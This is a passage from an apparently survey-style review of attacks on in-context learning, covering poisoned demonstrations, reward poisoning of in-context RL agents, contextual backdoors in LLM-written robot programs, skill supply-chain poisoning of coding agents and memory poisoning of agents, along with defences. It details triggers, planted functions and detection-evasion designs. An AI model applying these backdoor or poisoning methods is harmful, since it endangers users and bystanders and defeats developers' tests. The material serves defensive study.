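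It is less clear whether larger models are safer. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) derives a bound for linear attention when an adversary can shift the data by a limited amount. Under this bound, the shift a model can tolerate grows with the square root of the attention head's dimension (the length of the vectors it compares), so doubling it requires four times the dimension. The number of extra examples needed to maintain performance grows with the square of the shift.

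Anwar and colleagues found no consistent benefit from adding layers. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found one in *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification*, using an attack in which every added sentence is true. They repeatedly told GPT-2 models that Rafael Nadal is not good at basketball, then asked for his best sport. The 12-layer model switched its answer from tennis to basketball after two repetitions, the 24-layer model after eight and the 36-layer model after eleven. These models also differ in width, but the paper's mathematical analysis isolates the effect of depth. In their account, a deeper network fits the context in many small steps, so misleading examples disturb it less than they do a shallower network, which takes a few large steps.

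The two findings are compatible because a deeper model could resist a limited attack and still fail on some other input. Li and colleagues restricted the attacker to correct examples close to the boundary between two answers, whereas Anwar and colleagues let the attacker search for whatever numbers worked best.

### Training on altered examples

Anwar and colleagues also used their attack as a defence through adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model while it learns and trains it to give the right answer anyway. Training against attacks on three examples made the GPT-2 models considerably more robust to attacks on seven. Adding 100,000 adversarial steps to a model that had already finished ordinary training made it about as robust as a model trained adversarially throughout. Training against altered x values reduced accuracy on unaltered examples only slightly, while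 training against altered labels reduced it moderately. The task was only linear regression, and the team warns against reading too much into the success.

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, October 2026) gives a stronger theoretical result for a different threat. The demonstrations stay clean, and the attacker alters the query, which for a robot would be the live camera image. The model sorts points into two classes, and the directions that separate the classes change from task to task. Kumano proves that a sufficiently deep linear transformer, adversarially trained across many such tasks, approaches the lowest error any classifier could achieve under attack, even on new tasks. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of demonstrations.

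Ordinary training can't reach the robust optimum, even with unlimited data. The best classifier for honest inputs relies heavily on features that vary little within a class, because they are normally reliable. An attacker can do a lot of harm with a small change to such a feature. The robust classifier in effect adds a constant to every feature's variance, so no single feature receives too much weight. It may be less accurate on honest inputs, and it needs more demonstrations. The proof does not cover false demonstrations, and Kumano describes the theory of attacks on in-context learning as relatively underexplored.

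### Early attacks on language models

Experiments on language models seem at first to contradict dilution. *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced an attack called advICL and tested it on models that are now several generations old. Each model received one, four or eight labelled texts as demonstrations, followed by a new text to classify. The attacker could insert, delete or swap characters and replace words in the demonstrations, but could not change their labels or the new text. Each altered demonstration had to stay close in meaning to the original, as measured by an automatic similarity score.

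The attack worked better with more demonstrations. On DBpedia, a set of short encyclopedia entries sorted by topic, it turned 59.39% of LLaMA-7B's correct answers into wrong ones with one demonstration, 91.33% with four and 97.72% with eight. The rate was higher with eight demonstrations than with one in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. In one case, a few small edits, including "Rievr" for "River", changed the model's classification of a footballer from athlete, at 89% confidence, to artist, at 48%.

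This is consistent with dilution because the attacker in advICL could alter every demonstration. Even with eight demonstrations, all eight could be edited, so there were no unaltered examples to dilute the false content.

That explains why extra demonstrations didn't help, but not why they hurt. In the small linear model, altering every label by a bounded amount has the same effect with four examples as with forty. Extra demonstrations probably hurt because the attack tried one edit after another until the answer changed, and a longer prompt gave it more words to try.

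Wang and colleagues also searched for altered demonstrations that would work on texts the attacker had never seen, and the results support this reading. On DBpedia, these demonstrations reduced accuracy by 72.95% of its original value with one demonstration and 72.32% with eight. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the reduction shrank from 20.05% to 9.66%, although it grew on the other two datasets. When the attacker couldn't tailor the edits to a known query, a longer prompt no longer consistently strengthened the attack. This variant more closely resembles tampering with a robot's recording before knowing exactly what the robot will see.

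### Poisoning a pool of examples

*Data Poisoning for In-context Learning* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who alters the pool from which a system later draws its demonstrations. An attacker using its method, ICLPoison, does not need to know the query, the model in use or the number of examples in the prompt. The attacker uses an open model as a stand-in and looks for edits that change its hidden states, the internal vectors that represent the task. The edits leave the labels correct and can replace up to five words with synonyms, change up to five characters or append up to five tokens (short pieces of text).

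When He and colleagues replaced words with synonyms in every example in the pool, Llama2-7B's accuracy on movie-review sentiment fell from 88.6% to 18.5%. Guessing between the two labels would give about 50%, so the model was either choosing the opposite label most of the time or giving answers that were neither label, but the accuracy figures don't show which. The researchers aimed only to lower accuracy.

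GPT-4 did better, dropping from 95.1% to 81.5% on the same task and by about ten points overall. The attacker had prepared the edits on Llama2-7B, so GPT-4 may have done better partly because it differs from that model.

Random labels in the examples did much less damage on movie reviews, where Llama2-7B still reached 82.1%. On a four-way emotion task, it dropped from 73.1% to 43.6%. The small linear model depends entirely on its labels, so it doesn't reliably show which part of an example a language model will use.

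He and colleagues also varied the share of the pool that the attacker controlled. Altering 10% of the pool reduced accuracy by more than 7%, and altering 20% reduced it by 15%. Each prompt contained five examples drawn at random, so about 41% of prompts would contain at least one altered example with 10% of the pool altered, and about 67% with 20% altered. Altering a small share of a large archive can therefore affect many decisions, even if most of the examples in each prompt are unaltered.

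Rewriting the examples with GPT-4 before use removed most of the effect of appended tokens, raising accuracy on movie reviews from 20.4% to 80.2%. Against synonyms, accuracy recovered only to 52.1%. A rewrite is supposed to preserve meaning, so it also tends to preserve an attack that uses ordinary words.

### Rewards as context

An agent that learns by trial and error can use its own past steps as context. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2023, takes a list of these steps, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state, and chooses an action for the current state. During pretraining, it learns to predict the best action from such lists across many tasks. On a new task, its weights stay fixed, but it can improve as the list grows.

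Reward poisoning usually means corrupting rewards while an agent trains. Most agents don't use rewards to choose actions after training, so corrupting them then has no effect. DPT still uses them, so it remains vulnerable to poisoning. Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović studied this vulnerability in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (ICML 2026).

Their simplest task is a five-armed bandit, named after slot machines. At each of 500 steps the agent pulls one of five arms and receives a reward. Every arm has its own average between 0 and 1, and individual rewards scatter around it. The agent has to find the best arm while wasting as few pulls as possible. Its regret is the total it loses by not always pulling the best arm:

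regret = sum over all steps of (average reward of the best arm − average reward of the chosen arm).

Choosing an arm worth 0.5 when the best is worth 0.8 adds 0.3 to the regret. An agent that chose at random for all 500 steps would have an expected regret of about 167.

The attacker adds a fixed amount to the rewards of each arm, positive or negative. The contamination rate, ε, is the probability that any given step carries the false reward instead of the true one. At ε = 0.4, about 200 of the 500 rewards are false, and the agent isn't told which. The attacker's budget, B, limits the size of the five shifts taken together, measured as the square root of the sum of their squares. In slightly simplified form, the attacker tries to maximise

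−(agent's total true reward) − 10 × max(0, size of the shifts − B).

The attacker can exceed the budget B but incurs a penalty for doing so. The main experiments use B = 3, which is enough to shift one arm's reward by 3 or all five arms' rewards by about 1.3 each. These shifts are large, since the uncorrupted average rewards lie between 0 and 1.

A much smaller shift can mislead an agent that chooses arms by their average observed reward. Suppose the best arm has a mean reward of 0.8 and the next best 0.6. If the attacker subtracts 1 from the best arm's reward in 40% of steps, its observed average falls to 0.4 and the second arm looks better. Playing longer does not help, because the proportion of corrupted rewards stays the same.

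### Training DPT against its attackers

Sasnauskas and colleagues' defence, AT-DPT, adds a stage of adversarial training. They run 200 bandit tasks at once, each with its own attacker. In every round, the agent plays with corrupted rewards, the attackers adjust their reward shifts to reduce its performance further, and the agent trains to identify the arm with the best true rewards from the corrupted history. The bandit version takes 20 rounds and about 24 minutes of GPU time, compared with 3.4 hours for the original pretraining.

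The table gives average regret at 40% contamination. Lower regret is better. Thompson sampling is a classical bandit method that chooses arms using its current probability distribution for each arm's average reward. The method in the last row is designed for contaminated rewards and discards each arm's highest and lowest rewards before averaging.

| Method | No attack | Random shifts | Attacker trained against that method |
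|---|---|---|---|
| DPT | 11.5 | 37.2 | 59.4 |
| AT-DPT | 13.0 | 38.7 | 24.2 |
| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 34.2 | 94.3 |
| Trimmed-mean method (crUCB) | 15.8 | 31.8 | 82.5 |

The attack raised DPT's regret from 11.5 to 59.4. Adversarial training reduced regret under attack to 24.2 but raised it by 1.5 points when there was no attack. Both classical methods did worse than DPT under attack, including the one designed to handle contamination.

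Random shifts within the same budget (middle column) hurt AT-DPT more than shifts chosen by a trained attacker, and AT-DPT did no better against them than ordinary DPT. Adversarial training seems to have taught AT-DPT to recognise the patterns that effective attackers use, which random shifts don't follow. Training against random shifts instead gave less protection from the attacker trained against DPT, with a regret of about 40 compared with about 24 for AT-DPT. AT-DPT's defence did carry over to stronger attacks of the same type. A model trained with a budget of 1 had a regret of 28.5 when the budget was 3 and 34.9 when it was 5.

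The advantage was larger in another test, where the arms were related because two hidden numbers determined the average rewards of all ten. DPT's regret rose from 3.35 to 71.42 under attack, while AT-DPT's was 3.89 without an attack and 2.49 with one, a difference within the error margins. A false reward for one arm is easier to discount here because the model can compare it with rewards from the other nine arms, which depend on the same two numbers. Sasnauskas and colleagues similarly suggest that the model has learned which tasks are plausible and can disregard rewards that no plausible task would produce.

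### An attacker that watches the agent

In these tests the attacker fixed its shifts in advance. The researchers also trained an adaptive attacker, a transformer that reads the agent's past actions and true rewards and chooses each false reward accordingly. Against this attacker, an AT-DPT model trained only against fixed shifts had a regret of 88.1 (95% interval ±20), compared with 97.9 for ordinary DPT, so the defence gave almost no protection. Training AT-DPT against adaptive attackers instead reduced its regret to 37.1.

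The adaptively trained version had higher regret than the version trained on fixed shifts, both without an attack (21.3 compared with 13.8) and against fixed shifts (38.0 compared with 22.8). A developer therefore has to decide which kind of attacker to expect, and a wrong guess can substantially increase regret.

The figure of 37.1 may understate the true risk. The researchers paired each model with an attacker trained against a different copy, so that no model was tested on the attack it had trained with. This tests generalisation fairly, but a determined attacker would train against the deployed model. Anwar and colleagues found that attacks transfer poorly between separately trained copies, which is a reason to run that harder test as well. However, false rewards in a bandit may transfer more easily than finely tuned numbers in a regression prompt.

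### Gridworlds and a simulated room

In Darkroom2, unlike in the bandit, the agent's actions change its situation. The agent moves around a 5 × 5 grid for 200 steps and can observe only its own position. One hidden square gives a reward of 1 for every step spent there, and another gives 2. The attacker can add 1 to or subtract 1 from the reward the agent observes, depending on the square and the action, within an overall budget of 10.

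At 40% contamination, DPT's average total reward fell from 306.8 to 143.5, less than the 200 an agent would collect by standing on the lesser goal from the start. AT-DPT earned 242.2 against attackers trained to defeat it. Without an attack, it earned 267.4, about 13% less than DPT. Natural policy gradient, a standard reinforcement-learning method, earned 228.9 under an attack aimed at it and 241.7 without one. It is nearly as robust as AT-DPT, but it needed 100 episodes of practice on each new grid, whereas DPT adapts within one episode.

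In one attack from the middle of training, the attacker added 1 to the reward of the best square, so the agent observed a 3 instead of a 2. DPT had never encountered a reward of 3 in pretraining, and it moved to a low-reward square and stayed there. A defence that only looked for suspiciously low rewards would have missed this attack. By the next round of training, DPT had learned to ignore the false value.

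The setting closest to a robot is Miniworld, a simulated 3D room with four coloured boxes. The agent navigates from images of 25 × 25 pixels and earns a reward for each step spent next to the correct box, but it isn't told which box is correct. DPT's reward dropped from 110.0 to 70.2 under attack, while AT-DPT earned 112.7 without an attack and 104.8 with one. The intervals extend roughly 15 to 24 points either way, so the evidence that AT-DPT earns more than DPT is much stronger under attack than without one.

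### What adversarial training needs

Only the rewards were false in these experiments. The recorded states and actions were accurate, and no demonstration was replaced. Many robot policies that follow demonstration prompts don't read rewards, so the numbers don't apply to them.

The attacks were also untargeted, meaning they did not aim for a particular bad arm or square. Redirecting the agent to a chosen arm looks feasible in principle, because adding 2 to that arm's rewards in 40% of steps stays within the budget of 3 and raises its observed average by 0.8, which is often enough to make it look like the best arm. But the researchers did not test targeted attacks, so the results show only that an attacker can disrupt the agent's decisions, not that an attacker can control them.

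The defence depends on an oracle, a source that supplies the correct action for every training situation even though the rewards are corrupt. In a bandit, the developer knows each arm's true average reward and can look up the best arm. Replacing 30% of the oracle's answers with the second-best arm raised AT-DPT's regret from 24.2 to 41.2 under attack and from 13.0 to 25.9 without an attack. For a robot folding laundry, somebody would have to provide the right movement in every corrupted situation, and mistakes in those labels would weaken the defence in the same way.

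More fundamentally, adversarial training can help only if the context still contains enough correct information to identify the task. When 40% of rewards are corrupted, most are still correct, and with enough of them a model can learn to distinguish the correct rewards from the corrupted ones. If an attacker replaces a robot's only recording, all of the task information in its context is false, and adversarial training can't teach the policy to infer what the owner intended.

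## Poisoned examples for language models that write robot programs

Some robots run programs that a language model writes for each task. Each example in the model's input then pairs an instruction with a program, which people can read far more easily than a recording of joint movements. But the program consists mostly of function names, and the robot's behavior depends on the code behind them.

### From an instruction to a program

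The model's input contains a description of the job, a few worked examples and the new instruction. One example might pair "microwave the bread" with commands to walk to the kitchen, find the microwave, put the bread in it and switch it on. If the new instruction is to fetch a parcel from the hallway, the model writes a similar program by following the pattern in the examples. An interpreter on the robot runs the program line by line, and each command uses the camera, an object detector or the motors.

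ProgPrompt and VoxPoser, both from 2023, work this way. ProgPrompt writes plans for household tasks in Python. VoxPoser writes programs that build a three-dimensional map of the workspace, marking where the robot's hand should go and what it should avoid. A motion planner then follows the map.

In a newer system, described in *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), one model writes, tests and freezes a set of robot tools, and another picks a tool, looks at the result and picks again. On five simulated tasks, four models had a success rate of 53% with this system, up from 18% when they commanded the gripper directly. In *CaP-X* (2026), a benchmark of 12 models, success fell when the models lost access to functions written by people. Robots programmed by language models thus still rely on libraries of functions, which an attacker can exploit.

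### From altered examples to a hidden defect

*Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known attack on these systems, the Contextual Backdoor Attack (CBA). The attacker alters some of the worked examples so that whenever the instruction contains a certain word, the program calls one extra function. The model learns this pattern and applies it to new instructions. The extra function does its stated job until a particular object appears in the robot's camera view, and then it carries out the attacker's action.

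Suppose the kitchen robot's owner asks it to put the cup away carefully. The poisoned examples have taught the model to add a function called "steady the arm" whenever a request includes the word "carefully". The program looks sensible, and the robot puts the cup in the cupboard. But when the function detects a blue phone on the counter one day, it makes the robot drop the cup in the bin.

CBA therefore has two triggers, a word in the instruction that makes the model write the defect and an object in the scene that makes the defect run. A developer who reads programs written for instructions without the word won't find the defect, and a test with the word but without the object will pass. If a tenth of the test instructions contained the word and one test scene in fifty contained the object, only about one test in 500 would reveal the attack.

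In practice, the attack stays hidden mainly because it also needs a particular kind of object in view. The trigger words for ProgPrompt were "put", "give" and "set", which are common in commands to a household robot. Common words make the attack more reliable, because the user is likely to say one without prompting. The words don't have to match exactly. In tests on a small robot car, the attack worked 83% of the time with misspellings such as "slo" for "slowly", and 75% and 85% of the time with two related words that weren't in the poisoned examples. Any object of the right kind can serve as the visual trigger, because the function calls an ordinary object detector. Five different pictures of kites activated a kite backdoor in 86.9% of cases on average.

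The attacker has to get the altered examples into the user's prompt. Liu and colleagues describe an attacker who "infects" a public model through its examples, but examples in one person's prompt don't affect other users. The attack makes the most sense if the attacker runs a service that adds the examples to every request, or distributes a prompt library that developers copy.

### How one model revises the examples and another judges them

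Poisoned examples picked at random work badly, so Liu and colleagues used language models to improve them. They started with a pool of 100 examples, half of them poisoned. In each of 20 rounds, the target model wrote a program from a sample of the pool, and a judge model scored how well the program fitted the pattern in the attacker's examples. A third model then reworded the examples. It identified words that seemed unnatural and proposed replacements, explaining why each word seemed unnatural and how the replacement should help. It changed only the wording of the instructions and the task description, not the example programs.

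The judge improved as well, because another model revised its instructions. The procedure follows the mathematics of generative adversarial networks, in which two networks train against each other:

min over examples, max over judge's instructions: average of [log D(pair from the pool) + log(1 − D(new instruction, program written for it))].

D is the judge's score, between 0 and 1. Better judging instructions raise the total by separating the pool from the target model's own attempts, while better examples lower it by making the two harder to tell apart. Only text changes, and all the weights stay fixed.

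An ablation, which removes parts of a method to see what they contribute, suggests that the repeated judging matters most. On NLVR, a test of statements about pairs of images, the full method succeeded in 90.5% of cases. Without the step-by-step explanations, it succeeded in 78.4%. With the explanations but no contest between the models, it succeeded in 24.8%. Randomly chosen examples succeeded in 20.6%.

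### Results in simulation

In the main experiments, the target was GPT-3.5-turbo with eight examples in its prompt, four of them poisoned. Attack success in the table counts only runs with both triggers present. Unwanted activation is the share of instructions without a trigger word for which the model still wrote the defect. The last four rows come from Visual Programming, which edits images and answers questions about them, but does not control a robot.

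| System and task | Attack success | Unwanted activation | Clean performance, before and after poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProgPrompt, household tasks | 82.5% | 7.5% | 18% → 16% |
| VoxPoser, 13 manipulation tasks | 83.3% | 6.7% | 66.7% → 63.3% |
| Statements about image pairs | 90.5% | 9.5% | 62.4% → 61.9% |
| Questions about images | 86.6% | 7.1% | 50.5% → 48.8% |
| Image editing | 87.0% | 10.9% | 66.4% → 63.0% |
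| Object tagging | 92.5% | 9.4% | 77.6% → 76.8% |

These were targeted attacks. The one on ProgPrompt aimed to make the robot throw away a blue mobile phone on a coffee table. In one VoxPoser run, the user asked the robot to put the rubbish near a red tomato into a can, but it put the tomato in the can.

An older method, ICLAttack, inserts a trigger phrase into the examples without optimising them. It reached 66.7% on VoxPoser, but its unwanted activation was 50%, so the model often wrote the defect even without the trigger. Optimising the examples mainly taught the model to leave the defect out when the trigger was absent. Even so, unwanted activation on ProgPrompt was 7.5%. If the errors were independent, a developer who read 20 trigger-free programs would have about a 79% chance of seeing the planted call at least once, but would still have to recognise an ordinary-looking function as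 suspicious.

Two further ablations on the image pairs show that attack success and unwanted activation both rise as the model follows the poisoned examples more closely. Both increased when the poisoned share went from one example in eight to all eight. Replacing GPT-3.5-turbo with Google's Gemini raised attack success to 94.3% and doubled unwanted activation to 19%. Liu and colleagues suggest that Gemini is better at learning from examples and so learns the poisoned behavior too readily.

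The attacker can pursue other goals by planting a different function. Such attacks shut down the small car in 82% of runs and sent pictures of bystanders' faces to an outside server in 90%. In image editing, a function that generated useless images in the background increased the running time from about 3 seconds to 12.

### Tests on two vehicles

The small car was a JetBot, a hobby robot that drove on an indoor model road. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote its programs from 12 examples, six of them poisoned. The visual trigger was a picture of a dog in a helmet, placed beside the lane. In 20 runs of each task, the attack succeeded 100% of the time in lane keeping, 90% in avoiding another car and 95% in parking. Without the picture, the JetBot still left its lane, hit the other car or failed to park in 20% to 25% of runs. If the attack figures count the same kinds of failure, the picture raised the failure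 rate by 65 to 80 percentage points.

The full-size test used a beta version of a commercial self-driving system on a closed road, with cardboard boxes as obstacles. The instruction was to go straight slowly and stop behind the box. The vehicle hit the boxes in eight of ten runs with an A4-sized picture of the dog present, and in none of ten without it. With only ten runs, the 95% interval for the true collision rate with the picture present is wide, from about 49% to 94%.

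The camera had recognised the dog in those eight runs. In the other two, distance and viewing angle prevented detection. The language model had already written the program, so the attack's success on the road depended on an object detector. In three of the eight collisions, the vehicle began to warn and brake, but only in the last half second.

### The function the attacker has to supply

The attacker puts the harmful code in a function installed on the robot beforehand, perhaps during a routine software update, and gives the function a plausible description. The poisoned examples contain no harmful code. In the experiments, the function had an ordinary name such as "enter", for walking into a room.

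This assumption considerably limits the result. An attacker who can install code with access to the camera and motors wouldn't need to poison any examples, because they could put the check for the blue phone in a function the robot already uses for every task. Poisoned examples add control over which programs call the function. Liu and colleagues therefore showed that poisoned examples can make a model insert a call of the attacker's choice, but not that examples alone can make a safe robot harmful.

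The planted function also explains how the attack on ProgPrompt could succeed 82.5% of the time when the robot completed only 18% of its normal tasks. The model had to write a whole plan correctly to complete a normal task, but only one line to carry out the attack, because the function contained the rest.

*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey, classifies CBA as an attack on in-context learning and treats supply-chain attacks, which tamper with components from outside suppliers, as a separate type. CBA is both, so deleting the examples is only a partial repair. The model stops writing new programs with the defect, but saved programs still call the function, and the function remains on the robot.

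The assumption is more plausible now than in 2024, at least for software agents. Coding agents load "skills", packages of instructions and code that other people publish. *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (Qu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one public marketplace offers more than 630,000 skills with no mandatory security review. In *PhantomSkill* (2026), Lin and Yu hide harmful behaviour in a skill's helper files, disguise it as careless programming and activate it with a trigger, much like CBA's function.

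*EVOMAL* (2026) studies coding agents that write new skills from the material they read. Such an agent can copy an attacker's code into its own trusted library under a name it picked, so the attacker may not need to plant a function there. The robot tools of Ge and colleagues also stay in use for later tasks once they pass validation. A tool that misbehaved only when a blue phone was in view would pass unless the test scene included one.

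### Countermeasures

Liu and colleagues tried defences at three stages: the prompt, the program and the moving vehicle.

A filter that looks for out-of-place words in the prompt flagged only two of 20 poisoned instructions, because words like "red" and "yellow" are normal in descriptions of images. Adding up to eight clean examples to the prompt lowered attack success only from 95.2% to 80.6%. Clean examples without the trigger word show the model what to write when the word is absent, which the attacker wants it to learn anyway, so they don't contradict the poisoned ones. A clean example containing the trigger word should help more, but the user doesn't know the word. When a retrieval program chose the most relevant examples, 42% of those it chose were poisoned, and the attack still succeeded 87.6% of the time.

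In *Rethinking Reasoning*, a survey of backdoors that exploit a model's reasoning, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) write that rigorous scrutiny of the examples limits attacks of this type. For CBA, that scrutiny has to include the functions. An automatic scanner for backdoors in Python flagged 5% of the generated programs. Five Python developers examined 20 of the programs and flagged none while the function's code was hidden. When they could read that code, they found the defect in 65% of cases, taking 15.4 minutes on average.

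The best result came from a monitor that calculated a risk score from the JetBot's driving, not its program, and stopped the car whenever the score passed a threshold. Over 20 test cases, attack success fell from 95% to 25%, while clean performance fell by 10%. The monitor was built to prevent crashes, so it would not have stopped the car from photographing faces.

### Would newer models fall for it?

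GPT-3.5-turbo, Davinci-002 and the first Gemini all date from 2023 or earlier. Non-exhaustive searches of preprints in late 2026 found no direct replication of CBA on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest evidence comes from agents that write software.

Qu and colleagues hid harmful code in the worked examples of 1,070 skill documents and gave them to agents running five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Depending on the combination of model and agent software, the agent wrote or ran the harmful code in 11.6% to 33.5% of cases, and ran it in 2.3% to 27.1%. The examples worked better than plain instructions to do the same harmful things. With Sonnet 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code, the examples succeeded 25 times and the instructions never did. The model GLM-4.7 ran the harmful code in 2.4% of cases in Claude Code and in 27.1% in OpenHands, which has no safeguards of its own.

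These rates are far below CBA's 82.5%, but the comparison probably makes the newer models look more resistant than they are. The documents showed the harmful code openly, so a model trained to refuse such code could recognize it, while CBA's examples show only a call to a function with an innocent name. The one document that worked on all three models in Claude Code also looked the most ordinary. It contained nine lines that changed where the computer downloads Python packages from, and the models treated this as routine setup.

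Other results are mixed. *SkillJect* (2026) collected malicious skills already online and found that agents rejected or ignored most of the bad instructions in them. In *Hidden in the Comments*, Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026) put instructions to write insecure code into a program's comments and asked ten small open models to complete the program. Between 77.4% and 92.3% of the completions had a security weakness of at least medium severity, compared with 1.7% to 5.1% on ordinary tasks. The models wrote the flaw themselves, with no planted function. However, the attack used direct instructions rather than examples, and the study included no closed models.

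### Backdoors in the system prompt

Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *TrojanRobot*, attacked a robot arm through the part that interprets images. In the target system, a language model turns the user's instruction into steps and lists the objects involved, a vision-language model finds those objects in the camera image, and a controller moves the arm. The attacker is a contractor who builds the system for the victim and secretly adds a module between the language model and the vision-language model. This module receives the object list and the camera image. It edits the list if it detects a trigger object in the image, and otherwise passes the list on unchanged.

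In the main version, the module is an unmodified GPT-4o, and the backdoor consists of a short worked example and a rule in the system prompt (the standing instructions an operator gives a model). An alternative version stores the backdoor in the weights of a small fine-tuned model, as *From Prompt to Physical Action* (Xie and Wei-Kocsis, 2026) does for a robot car.

The module can edit the list in three ways. It can shift the order of the objects, so that an instruction to put the knife in the bin becomes one to put the bin in the knife. It can replace every object with the first one, so that nothing moves. Or it can replace the last object with one the attacker chooses, so that a knife meant for the fruit goes to a person.

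Wang and colleagues tested this on a physical UR3e arm with 18 everyday tasks and four vision models. On average, shifting the objects succeeded in 35% of trials, freezing the scene in 56%, and substituting the attacker's object in 44%. The fine-tuned version succeeded in 17%. The robot completed 59% of its tasks without an attack, and between 50% and 59% with the backdoor installed but no trigger in view.

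Results varied widely around these averages, depending on the vision model. With Qwen-vl-max, the robot completed 89% of normal tasks, and the substitution attack succeeded 83% of the time. With MiniGPT-v2, the figures were 31% and 0%. At least in this experiment, the more capable robot was easier to redirect. The attacker's module was the same in both cases, but the arm still had to find and reach the attacker's object.

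The module rarely failed. On stored photographs of the 18 tasks, it shifted the objects correctly in 14 (77.8%). The other four instructions named only one object, so it had nothing to shift. It sometimes mistook a blue bin or a blue umbrella for its trigger, a blue block. Blurring, compressing or adding noise to the images made little difference. A simpler check, comparing the objects in the user's instruction with those that reach the vision model, might work better. It would reveal a substituted person immediately, provided that the contractor didn't also build the check.

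*TrojanRobot* also compares its simulator results with CBA's and reports a slightly higher average. The CBA attack rates in that comparison match the published ones, so they appear to have been copied rather than measured again.

In *Silent Sabotage*, Obidov, Akki and colleagues (2026) put a rule in the system prompt of a language model that steers simulated robot dogs. The rule tells the model to order a stop if the robot's last moves include a turn, a step to the right and a step to the left. This trigger involves no strange word or object, so a filter on the instruction or the camera image would not detect it. With Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2-72B and Gemma-3-27B, the attack worked in 269 of 270 trials, and in the remaining one the robot left the room before the attack began. The researchers inserted the three moves into the history by hand, so the trials don't show how often a robot would make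 them in normal use. They also counted any failure to leave the room within four minutes as a successful attack, although robots without the trigger failed in up to two of every ten trials.

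## Poisoned records in an agent's memory

Many agents now collect their own worked examples instead of relying on people to write them into the prompt. After each task, the agent stores a record of the request and what it did. Before the next task, it looks up the most similar records and imitates them. Users don't have to explain the same job twice, but the agent can imitate a single bad record weeks later, whenever a similar task comes up.

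### How an agent chooses what to imitate

A typical record has two parts, a request and the steps the agent took. An embedding model, a network that gives similar texts or images similar vectors, turns the request into a vector. When a new request arrives, the agent compares its vector q with the vector m of every stored request, using the cosine similarity:

similarity(q, m) = (q · m) / (|q| × |m|).

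The result is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The agent takes the few records with the highest values, often three to five, and puts them in the language model's input as examples. RICL, the robot policy that searches an archive while it works, does much the same with camera images.

Suppose the kitchen robot has a planner with such a memory, and the request "put the cup away" has the vector (0.6, 0.8). A legitimate record about putting a mug in the cupboard has the vector (0.8, 0.6), so its similarity to the request is 0.96. A record about wiping the table has the vector (1, 0) and a similarity of 0.6. An attacker adds a record with the request "put the cup away" and steps that put the cup in the bin. Its similarity is 1, so the search ranks it first. The search compares only the requests, so harmful steps don't lower a record's rank.

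### Stored, retrieved and obeyed

A poisoned record changes a later action only if it passes three stages. The memory has to store it, the search has to retrieve it, and the agent has to obey it:

P(success) = P(stored) × P(retrieved, if stored) × P(obeyed, if retrieved).

If a poisoned record has a 90% chance of being stored, an 80% chance of being retrieved once stored, and a 50% chance of being obeyed once retrieved, the attack succeeds 36% of the time. Guaranteed storage would raise the success rate only to 40%, while halving the chance of obedience would cut it to 18%. A defender can stop the attack by reliably blocking any one of the three stages.

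Multiplying the rates works only if experimenters measure each one among the cases that passed the previous stage. Many papers use other denominators, so readers can't directly multiply their percentages.

### A trigger that retrieves the poisoned record

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) was an early attack of this kind. It added a few records to the agent's memory, each pairing a request that contained a trigger phrase with steps that ended in a harmful action, such as a sudden stop by a driving agent. A later request with the same phrase would retrieve those records.

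The phrase came from a computer search that replaced one token at a time. The search looked for a phrase that moves every request containing it into a tight cluster, far from ordinary requests. In simplified form, it minimised

λ × (spread of the triggered requests) − (their average distance from ordinary requests),

where λ balances the two aims. It also kept the text fluent and the harmful action likely. A triggered request lands in the cluster where the poisoned records are, and an ordinary request rarely does.

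Chen and colleagues tested the attack on an agent that plans a car's movements (Agent-Driver), one that answers questions, and one that searches hospital records (EHRAgent). On average, the agent retrieved poisoned records in 81.2% of cases, it then produced the target action in 59.4%, and the attack had its final harmful effect in 62.6%. Accuracy on ordinary requests dropped by less than one percentage point.

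The final effect occurred more often than the 48.2% obtained by multiplying 81.2% by 59.4%, because the three figures count different things. Retrieval counted as a success only if every retrieved record was poisoned, although one may be enough to mislead an agent. The final effect also doesn't seem to require the exact target action. In one version of EHRAgent based on Llama 3, the target action followed successful retrieval in 7.7% of cases, yet the final effect occurred in 68.9%.

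The paper's summary gives a poisoning rate below 0.1%, which holds for two of the three agents. Agent-Driver had 20 poisoned records among 23,000 (0.09%), and the question-answering agent had 4 among 10,000 (0.04%). EHRAgent had 2 among about 700, or nearly 0.3%.

This attack requires a lot of access. Chen and colleagues assumed that the attacker could write to the memory and inspect the embedding model, although triggers often worked on other embedding models. The trigger also has to appear in the later request, so the attacker must send that request or influence what the victim sends. Gowda (2026) reproduced the attack in *MEMSAD* and found that poisoned records were retrieved for 25% of requests without the trigger and 100% of requests with it.

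### Planting a record without write access

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MINJA, an attack that removes the need for write access to the agent's memory. The attacker is an ordinary user of an agent whose users all share one memory, and wants requests about one hospital patient to return another patient's data. The attacker asks normal questions about the first patient and adds a note claiming that the data has moved. The agent reasons as if the note were true, and the memory stores the question with that reasoning.

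The attacker then repeats the process with shorter and shorter notes. The agent retrieves the earlier poisoned records as examples, so it keeps making the false step even after the note is gone. The memory ends up with an ordinary question paired with wrong reasoning that the agent itself wrote.

On average, 98.2% of the attack requests produced a poisoned record, and 76.8% of the victims' later requests led the agent to the attacker's reasoning. The second figure covers all three stages, since Dong and colleagues tested the victims' requests even if some injections had failed. That figure ranged from 57.0% on one hospital database to 98.9% on a shopping agent.

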